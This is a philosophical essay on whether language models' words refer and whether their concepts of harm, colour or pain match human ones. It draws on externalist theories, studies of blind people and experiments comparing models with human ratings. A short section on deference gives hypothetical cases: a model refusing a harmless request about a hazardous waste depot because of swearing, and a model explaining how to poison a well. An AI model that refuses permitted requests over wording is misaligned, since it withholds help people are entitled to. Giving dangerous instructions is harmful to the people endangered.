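Putnam made a related point about words for kinds of things. Suppose a woman who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and says "that's a beech". She has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches, although nothing she knows separates them from elms. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. A few people learn to tell the trees apart, and everyone else defers to them by using "beech" for whatever they use it for. Fodor saw the botanist only as an instrument, whereas Putnam thought the botanist was part of the reason the woman's word means what it does.

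In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the argument from what people say to what they think. He imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. He was mistaken about arthritis, so he must have been thinking about arthritis. Burge then imagines that the same man, with the same physical history, had grown up among people who also use "arthritis" for some ailments of the thigh. His belief would then have been true, but it would have been about a different condition. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so the difference in what he believes must come from the people around him.

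Another of Burge's characters thinks that sofas are religious artefacts, but Burge holds that the character still has the concept of a sofa. The argument therefore isn't limited to natural kinds like elm or gold, and it could apply to the concept of harm.

### Peano and the ants

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can join a chain of this kind. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants' tracks are not about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Peano, even though it is false (Gödel made the discovery). Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which made the same false claim, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel.

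Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read has received a word with the same history. Neither Luke nor the model has had contact with Peano, so Mandelkern and Linzen infer that a lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano. Whether it does depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, which they leave open. If membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", they see no special difficulty, because connections among words are what a language model learns best.

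Their claim is only about the words a model produces, not about whether the model itself refers to anything. Words can refer even when the thing displaying them has no concepts, as the words in a printed biography do.

They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to exchange fairly normal messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy can write about Peano, which makes it plausible that someone cut off from the world can refer to things in it. But Izzy is a human who presumably means what he writes, so the example doesn't show that a system without intentions could do the same.

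### Borrowing without intentions

The aardvark condition seems to exclude any system that can't intend to follow other people's usage. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version, on which a speaker must intend a name to apply to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke refers to Peano even though his belief fits Gödel. They find more plausible a weaker version, which requires only an implicit intention to conform to the community, such as a small child might have. They do not claim to know whether language models can have such an intention.

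Koch argues that a model can do without it. He assumes that language models have no mental states at all, which makes his task harder, and reasons as follows:

1. Once a person has learned a name, her later uses of it need no special intention. People say "Obama" more or less automatically, and it is enough that they don't decide to use the name differently.
2. When she first learns the name, something must ensure that she will go on using it as others do. In people, an intention to do so usually serves this purpose.
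3. In a language model, the design serves the same purpose, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them.

If this is right, names in the model's output refer to whatever they refer to in the training texts. Kripke wanted to exclude cases like the aardvark, and Koch says developers can do so by building a system in which such cases don't occur. He accepts that someone could also train a system to depart from human usage.

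He extends the argument to what he calls paradigm terms, whose reference people fix using samples. "Water", for example, applies to anything that is the same liquid as the samples. He thinks terms for social kinds, such as "money", work this way too. "Harm" would qualify only if the standard examples of harm had something fairly objective in common. People who disagree about whether insults are harmful may doubt that they do.

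In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Mitchell Green rejects the third step, Koch's claim that models use words in "just the same way" as the writers of their training texts. Green points out that models build vectors from the statistics of enormous collections of text, which doesn't appear to be how people learn words. Nor can a text-only model look at a beach ball and describe it as red, as some of those writers could. But Koch's conclusion doesn't seem to need such a strong claim, since two people can learn a name in very different ways and still use it for the same person. Green concedes that a weaker premise might be enough, but he thinks there is an easier way to reach the conclusion.

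Green's alternative relies on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. A speaker can do this without understanding the words. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. His words would still mean that the dog barks, and what he said would be true or false. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would contain no words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their ordinary meanings. His conclusion covers words like "every" and "if", which don't name anything, as well as the names and kind terms that Koch discusses.

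If Green is right, it takes very little for a model's words to refer. But someone who had never heard of dogs could repeat the Swahili sentence correctly without coming any closer to having the concept of a dog. So a developer who learns that a model's word "harm" refers to harm learns almost nothing about the model's internal states.

### Libraries and new names

Some researchers compare language models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if the copy was made by accident, but only because the original word did. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative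 reference.

Language models often write sentences that nobody has written before, so they can't simply be copying. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word is a copy and refers to whatever the original word did. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole would be meaningless, since its words came together by chance. A second program starts with the same sentence and changes the name to produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably preserves the original's structure.

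A grammatical sentence can be nonsense, so preserving grammar is not always enough to make a model's output meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the output must be intelligible, meaning that a reader could understand it by following the conventions of English, and that it must be intelligible because the training texts were. On this account, a library-like system can write new sentences that are about the world.

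Names a model makes up are harder to explain. Suppose a user asks a model to write and name a poem, and the model calls it "Corvane Hill" and later remarks that "Corvane Hill" needs a better ending. Nobody has used this name for this poem before, so the model can't have inherited its reference from the training texts. Koch's argument from design doesn't cover the case either, because following the usage of the training texts can't explain what a name refers to if the name isn't in those texts. He does allow that a model could introduce a name by describing what it stands for.

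Such names would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that it may have them according to interpretationism, the view that a system has these states if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Interpretationism does not require consciousness or any particular internal mechanism. If it is correct, a model might also intend to follow its community's usage, and so meet Kripke's condition.

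Someone who prefers the library comparison could reply that the user named the poem by accepting the model's suggestion. This reply is plausible when a model talks with a person, but less plausible when two models exchange messages that nobody reads.

### From words to internal concepts

*Making AI Intelligible* (2021), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, is about AI systems in general, including those that don't write text. It opens with a rejected mortgage application. If a bank's system classifies an applicant as "high risk", something must make that output be about her chance of failing to repay the loan, not about her postcode or anything else the system may have relied on. Cappelen and Dever think externalist theories can explain this, but that philosophers must first revise them, because the existing versions assume a human speaker.

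Koch describes a method called anthropocentric abstraction. The method is to take a theory of how human words get their content, remove the features that merely happen to be human, and look for the more general pattern that remains. Koch tries this on Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Evans thought of this information as belief-like mental states, but in a language model it could be data about which words occur near the name. For "Barack Obama", the main source of those data is Obama, through the many people who have written about him.

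It is hard to know which features this method should remove. If borrowing requires the intention to follow others, a theory without that intention no longer explains borrowing. Lederman and Mahowald say that Cappelen and Dever make the meaning of generated text depend on what someone could learn by reading it. Such a theory may explain how people should interpret an output without showing that any state inside the system is a concept they share.

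Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, distinguishes two kinds of system in his argument about concepts. One is a medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. It succeeds only if the recommendation suits the patient's condition, so it would have internal states whose function is to track things like rashes and headaches. The other is a pure language model such as GPT-3, trained only to continue text. In his view, it can represent the word "rash" but not rashes. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly, but Butlin thinks it could have done so by representing which sentences are common. Using the model to answer questions about the world doesn't change this, because that use played no part in shaping its states.

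Coelho Mollo and Millière would disagree with him about GPT-3, because they think learning to predict text can sometimes produce states that track the world. His distinction is also harder to apply to current assistants, which are language models that developers have trained further to be useful. By his reasoning, the important question is whether that further training selected states for their success at something beyond text.

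According to Butlin, a system that has the concept of a rash must be able to recombine it with other concepts, as well as represent rashes. A system that can represent that a patient's skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to represent green skin and a red plant. A medical chatbot would need this ability to deal with unusual combinations of symptoms.

He then describes three ways in which philosophers think that a public word can give a person's concept its content, and argues that each would work for chatbots:

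- **Deference to experts.** The chatbot changes how it applies a concept when it learns that experts apply the word differently.
- **A shared tradition.** It takes for granted that its own concept and the public word are about the same thing, like someone who first hears of "prairie style" and acquires a concept of that kind of architecture from the phrase.
- **Reliance on reports.** Someone whose friend always mentions hearing a curlew can track curlews through what the friend says. A chatbot could likewise track headaches through patients' reports.

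A chatbot could therefore have the concept HEADACHE without ever having had a headache. Burge's patient has arthritis but lacks some textbook knowledge about it, whereas the chatbot would have the textbook knowledge but no experience of any ache. Butlin argues that the chatbot's concept could match ours in more than reference. When two people talk about "water", each normally takes it for granted that the other means water. If a chatbot's concept is tied to the public word in the same way, it corresponds to WATER and not to H₂O, even though both refer to the same substance.

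These arguments are compatible in part, because they are about different things:

| Argument | What has content | Which systems | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Words, possibly | Language models | Belonging to a speech community |
| Koch | Names and paradigm terms | Language models | Training that preserves human usage |
| Green | All words used grammatically | Language models | Sensitivity to grammar |
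| Lederman and Mahowald | Words and sentences | Language models and simpler text generators | A suitable causal link to human text, and perhaps intentions for new names |
| Cappelen and Dever | Outputs | AI systems in general | A version of externalism without its merely human features |
| Butlin | Internal concepts | Chatbots with tasks outside language | Suitable functions, recombination and a link to public words |

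### Is history enough?

Putnam's best-known argument for externalism is about a planet called Twin Earth. Its rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but consists of a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both believed the same things about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the word's history, which on Earth involved H₂O but not XYZ.

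In a 2025 reply, *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag calls the view that history alone fixes reference "naive externalism". He accepts that history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but argues that it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Water contains oxygen, so every causal chain that leads back to water also leads back to oxygen.

Appealing to experts doesn't easily solve this. Chemists use "water" for pure H₂O and not for pure oxygen, but they also use it for ordinary drinking water when they ask for a glass. Even in the laboratory, Ostertag notes, what they count as water can depend on how sensitive an experiment is to different isotopes. Speakers who defer to chemists would have to defer to just the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that a theory that leaves out speakers' beliefs and abilities can explain how they do this.

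Dretske faced the same problem with the child who might have learned OXYGEN instead of WATER, and suggested showing her rust. People can distinguish water from oxygen by how they sort things and by what they are trying to name. Mandelkern and Linzen could therefore reply that once English speakers have fixed what "water" refers to, by whatever means, a newcomer such as a model only has to take the word over from them.

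That reply leads back to Kripke's condition, since something has to connect the newcomer's use to theirs. Ostertag argues that for Kripke this connection always involves an intention. He doubts that models can have such intentions, but grants that nothing in principle prevents a model's words from referring if it can have them, or if reference doesn't require deference after all.

Internalists reject an earlier step of the argument. They hold that what a person's concept is about, or at least the part of its content that explains her behaviour, depends on what is inside her. An internalist can say that Burge's patient has his own concept, which covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints, and that he is wrong only about the word "arthritis". This explains why he treats both pains as the same ailment. It fits less well with how he responds to the doctor, because he concludes that something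 else is wrong with his thigh rather than saying that he has arthritis in his own sense of the word.

On a compromise view, the causal chain matters only because of something in the speaker's head. Koch cites Kipper and Soysal, who argue that such a chain fixes what a word refers to only if the speaker intends to refer to whatever the chain leads to. Luke would then be thinking of Peano as, roughly, whoever other people call "Peano". A language model could do the same only if it represented its words as belonging to a language it shares with others. But internalism isn't always more demanding than externalism. An internalist who thinks that only a concept's role in inference matters could credit a model with the concept whatever the history of its words.

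### What deference would secure

Butlin suggests that a system defers to experts if it is disposed to change its use of a concept to match theirs. In his example, a user consults a chatbot about a rash caused by a marker pen, and the chatbot calls the ink on the user's skin a "tattoo". The user corrects it, and it stops using the word for marks of that kind. Such a disposition requires no conscious intention, and researchers can test for it.

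The test must include bad corrections as well as good ones. If another user insists that any drawing on the skin is a tattoo and the chatbot changes its answer to agree, it is following whoever spoke last. Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction about arthritis, but he probably would not have accepted one from a stranger.

Harm poses a further problem because no experts can settle what the word covers, as botanists can for the names of plants. Toxicologists know which substances injure people, but they are not authorities on whether an insult harms someone. A model that defers to a community can't have a more definite concept than the community has. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave the reference of its words quite indeterminate. Developers who want the model to share their concept have to make clear whose usage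 it should follow.

Suppose they succeed. If the model then refuses to say where the hazardous waste depot is because the request is full of swearing, it has made a mistake about harm rather than correctly applied a different concept of its own. When the developer says that swearing does no harm in this case, she and the model disagree about the same thing, just as the doctor and the patient did.

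But someone can share a concept and still misapply it. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis for years and still applied it to his thigh. A model could likewise share the developers' concept of harm and explain how to poison a well because it wrongly predicted the poison would be too diluted to hurt anyone.

The model might also have the concept without relying on it. Burge's patient goes to his doctor because of what he believes about arthritis, so the concept he expresses with the word also guides what he does. A language model could instead use the word "harm" just as its developers do, and accept their corrections, while a separate state that tracks hostile wording controls its refusals. Intervening on the state associated with the word and checking whether refusals change would help show whether this has happened.

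## What perception, action and feeling add to human concepts

A language model learns the word "harm" from text, but the people who wrote that text had also felt pain and seen others get hurt. If experiences like these are part of the concept, a model could apply the word to the same things as its developers do and still have a different concept.

### How a child learns about dogs

Suppose a two-year-old lives next door to a spaniel. She sees it from the front, from behind and half hidden under a table, and she can walk round the table to see the rest. She strokes it and feels warm fur. When she pulls its tail, it moves away. She is fond of it, but its barking frightens her. One day she points at a sheep and says "dog", and her father tells her it is a sheep.

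A text-trained model learns only from written language, and an image-trained model learns from photographs, usually with labels or captions.

| | The child | Text-trained model | Image-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | A moving dog, from angles she chooses | Descriptions, which often leave out what everyone can see | Photographs of many dogs, from angles the photographers chose |
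| Handling | Fur, weight, and a dog that reacts to her | Stories about people stroking dogs | Photographs of people stroking dogs |
| Feeling | Fondness and fright | Words for fondness and fright | People's faces and postures |
| Correction | Her father's word for an animal they can both see | A penalty for a wrong next word, and later the raters' preferences | A penalty for a wrong label or caption |

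A child needs far less language than a large model does. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite estimates that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, at least a thousand times fewer than a large model's training text contains. Seeing and handling dogs presumably helps a child learn what a dog is from so little language, although her brain may also have useful structure from birth. But such experience can help her acquire the concept without being part of it.

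### Barsalou's view

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argues that perception is part of the concept. When the child strokes the spaniel, areas of her brain for sight, touch and movement are active. On Barsalou's account, her brain stores parts of this activity and re-creates them when she later thinks about dogs, a process he calls simulation. His theory belongs to a research programme called grounded cognition. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* explains that the programme arose in opposition to the idea that concepts are amodal symbols, which belong to no particular sense and work rather like words in a language of thought.

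Brain recordings give the theory some support. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites studies in which words for actions activated brain areas that control movement. However, a person might first understand the word "kick" and then imagine kicking, in which case the activity would result from understanding rather than being part of it.

In a strong version of the theory, a concept consists entirely of re-created perceptual and motor states, so a person who lacks a sense can't have the concepts that depend on it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces a similar idea to Aristotle, who claimed that nobody can think without mental images. It adds that people blind from birth seem to be counterexamples, since they talk much like sighted people and show no obvious lack of concepts.

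Findings from blind people also make the brain recordings harder to interpret. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes research in which blind and sighted people both represented the shapes of objects in a part of the brain usually associated with vision. In someone who has never seen anything, this activity could be a replay of touch, because people can feel shapes, but it can't be a replay of sight. Colour is a better test because nobody can feel or hear it.

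### What people learn without sight

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults. According to AOP's *Elephant or hippo* (2019), participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people arranged the animals in broadly similar ways. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that while both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Xie and Alanwar note in their review that blind people had learned colour least well.

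Language must have supplied much of this knowledge, since few people get to touch a rhino. Marina Bedny, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019), says that blind people infer what animals look like from what others say. Someone who knows that an animal is a mammal and lives on land, for example, can infer that it has legs. Colour was the weakest area, although "elephants are grey" is an easy fact to pass on. One explanation is that blind people mostly make inferences and memorise few descriptions, and an elephant's way of life gives little clue to its colour. But Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's talk is not much help in learning the typical colours of animals. If so, poor knowledge of colour doesn't show that blind people learn little from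 descriptions. A text-trained model would have the same gap wherever writers leave out what their readers can see for themselves.

Blind people know a good deal about how colour works in general. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that blind and sighted adults largely agree about which colours are similar. Both groups also think two strawberries are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. In another study by Bedny's group, participants heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* reports that blind and sighted people gave identical judgments. Participants could not have heard of these objects before,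 so they must have relied on general beliefs about colour.

Hauptman and colleagues tested this kind of inference with 60 man-made objects, arranged in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each object was likely to have. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. Blind people's estimates also correlated 0.82 with separate ratings of how much having many colours would help the object do its job. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and colours grab their attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

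People can know an object's colour without using it to categorise the object. *Haptic Compensation* mentions a study in which blind participants did not use colour to group fruits and vegetables, although most could name the colours. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted participants used silent gestures to convey words. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects that can't be picked up, but equally often for things that people handle. Blind people's own experience therefore seems to affect which parts of a concept come to mind, even when they share most of the relevant knowledge with sighted people.

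Sighted people also differ from one another in their concepts. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about which birds are similar. It notes that sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on appearance to judge this, while experts rely more on behaviour and ecology.

These results count against the strong version of Barsalou's theory. They fit well with a weaker version, in which perceptual states contribute to a concept when a person has them. But blind people still have touch, hearing and movement, so studying them can't show what somebody could learn from language without any senses.

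Hauptman and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the colour task. Its estimates correlated about 0.5 on average with those of both blind and sighted individuals, lower than the correlations between people. When they compared the colour differences within each pair of objects, GPT-4's differences correlated 0.60 with blind people's and only 0.23 with sighted people's. The model and the blind participants may have learned from similar evidence, but with just 30 pairs, the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance.

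### Rating 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated on the same 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through each sense, including the sense of what is going on inside their own bodies. The other five measured how much people experience it through actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or torso.

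People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared the models' agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons (models × scales) | No evidence that the model agreed less with people than they did with each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasantness, size, ease of imagining and similar | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

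GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about how they move than about what they perceive, or that knowledge of actions may depend more on having performed them.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether training on images helps, by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which they class as trained on images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which they class as trained on text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale relates to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26%. Training on images is a plausible reason, but the newer models also differed in other ways, and their makers had published little about how they trained them. Some of the scales unrelated to vision also had less room for improvement,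 since GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness, for example, already correlated 0.90 with people's. Hauptman and colleagues, however, describe the GPT-4 version they used as trained only on text. If Xu and colleagues are right about GPT-4, its colour estimates may not have come from language alone.

All of these figures describe the models' answers. On the excitement scale, for instance, the models had to rate how exciting human beings think each word is. A model can do well on this by predicting what people would say, whether or not its own states resemble theirs. A model may also have learned more than its poor answers show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites later work in which further training on some of the human ratings made models considerably better at rating sensory and motor experience. That training may have added new information or taught the models to use information they already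 had.

### Choosing the odd one out

In a simpler task, someone sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million such choices that people had made about photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Two models then made the same number of choices. Gemini Pro Vision received photographs, while GPT-3.5 received a name and a written description of each object.

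There are about 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects, so the researchers used a statistical method to estimate the remaining choices. The method gives each object a score of zero or more on each of 66 dimensions, chosen to predict the choices people made. To compare two objects, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. Suppose there were only two dimensions, "protective" and "red". A fire extinguisher scores 2 and 3, a helmet 3 and 0, and a strawberry 0 and 3. The extinguisher's similarity is 9 to the strawberry and 6 to the helmet, and the helmet's similarity to the strawberry is 0. The extinguisher and the strawberry are the most similar pair, so the helmet is the odd one out. Without the "red" dimension, the extinguisher would be most similar to the helmet, and the strawberry would be the odd one out.

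Du and colleagues found that many of the models' dimensions were similar to human ones, such as those for animals, food and vehicles. Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated more than 0.4 with a human one. But the human choices also depended on dimensions such as red, white, black and tubular, which the models' choices did not reveal. GPT-3.5 made finer distinctions between kinds of things, such as separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks.

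The comparison put GPT-3.5 at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it worked from written definitions, and a definition of a fire extinguisher may not mention that it is red. Du and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed descriptions bring a language model's choices closer to people's. But missing detail can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini was given the photographs and still showed no dimension for red.

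They also checked whether a model's choices match its internal states. For the text model Llama 3.1, similarities based on its choices correlated 0.55 with similarities based on its activations. For Qwen2-VL, which takes both images and text, the correlation was 0.38. Qwen2-VL's choices agreed with people's far better (0.70) than its activations did (0.42), so its concepts would have looked much more human-like in a study of its choices than in a study of those activations. However, the activations came only from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, and later parts of the network may have contained a more human-like structure.

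Researchers can also use a model's internal activations for the odd-one-out task instead of asking it questions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) takes the dot product of an image network's activations for each pair of objects. The pair with the highest value is treated as the most similar, which makes the third object the odd one out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used internal representations from a large Llama model to predict people's choices. The predictions were less accurate than they could have been, given how often people agree with one another.

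People and models may also judge similarity differently. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people paired "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", whereas language models paired "cat" with "rat" and "dryer" with "dishwasher". The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few examples, but they suggest that people sometimes group things they encounter together, while models more often group things of the same type.

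### Robins, penguins and compression

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied only internal vectors. They took vectors from more than 40 models for 1,049 items in 34 categories that Rosch, McCloskey and Glucksberg had asked people about in the 1970s. They then used *k*-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories.

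When Shani and colleagues used each model's best layer, the clusters matched the human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

Next they tested typicality by measuring whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. BERT's similarities correlated 0.38 with people's typicality ratings, and for most of the newer text-generating models the correlation was below 0.15. Typicality doesn't show up in this distance for those models, but they may store it in some other form, so the result doesn't mean they would call a penguin a typical bird if someone asked.

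Shani and colleagues' broadest claim is that models compress information aggressively while people preserve nuance. They score a way of grouping items as

*L* = complexity + *β* × spread,

where a lower score is better and they set *β* to 1. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The models' clusters consistently had lower scores than the human categories.

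A small invented example shows why this is weak evidence about people. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 1, sparrow at 2, penguin at 8 and trout at 9. *K*-means puts the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the trout. The complexity is 1 bit and the spread is 0.25, so *L* is 1.25. People put the penguin with the other birds, which gives a slightly lower complexity of 0.81 bits but a spread of about 7.17, so *L* is about 7.98. The human grouping scores badly because the model put the penguin near the trout. *K*-means also forms clusters by reducing this spread, which gives the model a large advantage. The result shows that human categories don't fit the model's distances especially well, but not that people compress information less efficiently in their own heads.

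### What comes to mind

For abstract concepts, Chlapanis and colleagues used a more open-ended test. They asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind for words such as "justice". A person given "art" might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. Another language model sorted the answers into categories, such as sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words. When people re-sorted the answers of three models, the overall result barely changed.

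For each word, they calculated the share of answers in each category. They then checked whether these shares varied from word to word in the same way for models and people. For example, if people mention feelings more often for "grief" than for "theory", a model that does the same will have a higher correlation.

| | Abstract words | Best model with people | People with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
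| Experiment 1 | 293 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Experiment 2 | 236 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

In the first experiment, the models gave many more word associations than people did and mentioned internal states much less. Larger models were not reliably more similar to people. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, even when they came from different companies.

The gap looks larger than it would between two individuals because the human figures compare one group's average answers with another's, and averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each person. Xie and Alanwar describe a study that found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings of words like "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that everyone shared their own. Ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than ten people answering once, and one person would probably also fall short of 0.97.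 In the first experiment, the models also answered English translations of words from a German study. These points could explain part of the gap, but they don't explain why models from different companies lean so consistently towards word associations.

The same models did much better when researchers gave them 14 scales on which to rate 751 nouns, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch or morality. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. So the models can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but they seldom mention emotion unprompted. The blind people who could name the colours of fruit but did not sort fruit by colour showed a similar pattern.

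*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used feature lists, similarity ratings and odd-one-out choices to estimate how people and models organise concepts. People's concepts had much the same structure in all three tasks, while the structure of the models' concepts changed with the task. The study tested earlier models, but the Grounding Gap experiments suggest that the choice of task still matters a great deal.

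### PAIN

Someone born blind can know that tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to green, but she seems not to know how red looks. Not knowing how pain feels seems a much more serious gap in someone's grasp of the concept PAIN, because how it feels is most of what people care about in pain. A few people are born unable to feel pain. They can learn that it usually follows an injury and that people try to avoid it, and they can comfort a child with a broken arm. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for them to have the concept PAIN.

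On the experience view, a person can have some concepts only after having the relevant experience. The best-known argument for a view like this is based on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. Many philosophers conclude that she acquires a new concept of red, one that nobody could have given her in words. By the same reasoning, someone who has never felt pain lacks the concept that other people use when they think "this hurts".

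On the deference view, a person can have the concept PAIN by using the word to mean what other people mean by it, and Butlin's chatbot could have HEADACHE in the same way. In Wittgenstein's beetle-in-the-box example, which Xie and Alanwar retell, everyone has a box that only they can look into, and everyone calls whatever is in their own box a "beetle". People could talk to each other about beetles even if the boxes contained different things. If "pain" works like this, the private feeling does not fix the word's public meaning, and a system that feels nothing could use the word correctly.

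The two views may be partly about different concepts. Mary could think about the colour red before she left the room, and afterwards she could think about it in a new way, much as someone who has only the concept H₂O might later acquire the concept WATER. Similarly, there could be one concept of pain that people can learn from others and another that requires having felt pain. A model might have only the first, which would let it correctly tell a user that a torn muscle hurts but not recognise any pain of its own.

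### When a model says it is in pain

Suppose a model writes "I am in pain". On the experience view, a system that has never felt anything can't use this sentence to express the thought a person would. On the deference view, the sentence can mean what it would mean if a person wrote it, but it may be false. On either view, the sentence is poor evidence that the model feels pain.

A child learns the word "pain" when she has fallen over and is crying, so she connects it to a state she is in. Text training instead connects the word to what people wrote about their states. As a result, a model can describe its evidence as a person would, without having had the experience. In the colour experiment, GPT-4 explained its estimate for an instruction manual by writing "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never looked through any manuals.

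A model's denial that it has feelings isn't much better evidence than a claim that it does. If raters prefer denials, training will make them more common whatever the model's internal states are. Either report would be more informative if researchers could show that it depends on an internal state of the right kind, and that the model did not learn to give it just because people write or reward such sentences.

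Researchers have started to find emotion-related internal states in language models. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sofroniew and colleagues that identified directions for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues that found components that control how language models express emotion. In their own experiments, Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 3 models to look for features that correlated with human ratings. For most kinds of experience, the best features had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8, although picking the best of many candidates tends to inflate such figures. When they artificially strengthened a feature for internal states, one of the models mentioned internal states 9.4% more often.

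These features help explain how a model writes about emotion, but representing an emotion is different from having one. A doctor can think about a patient's headache without having one. A direction for sadness might represent the sadness of a character in a story, of the user, or of the kind of person who would write the next sentence. Researchers could compare how active this direction is when a character is grieving, when the user is grieving, and when the model has failed at a task and the text mentions no one's feelings. Activity in the last case would be more interesting, but it might still represent how a person would feel after failing.

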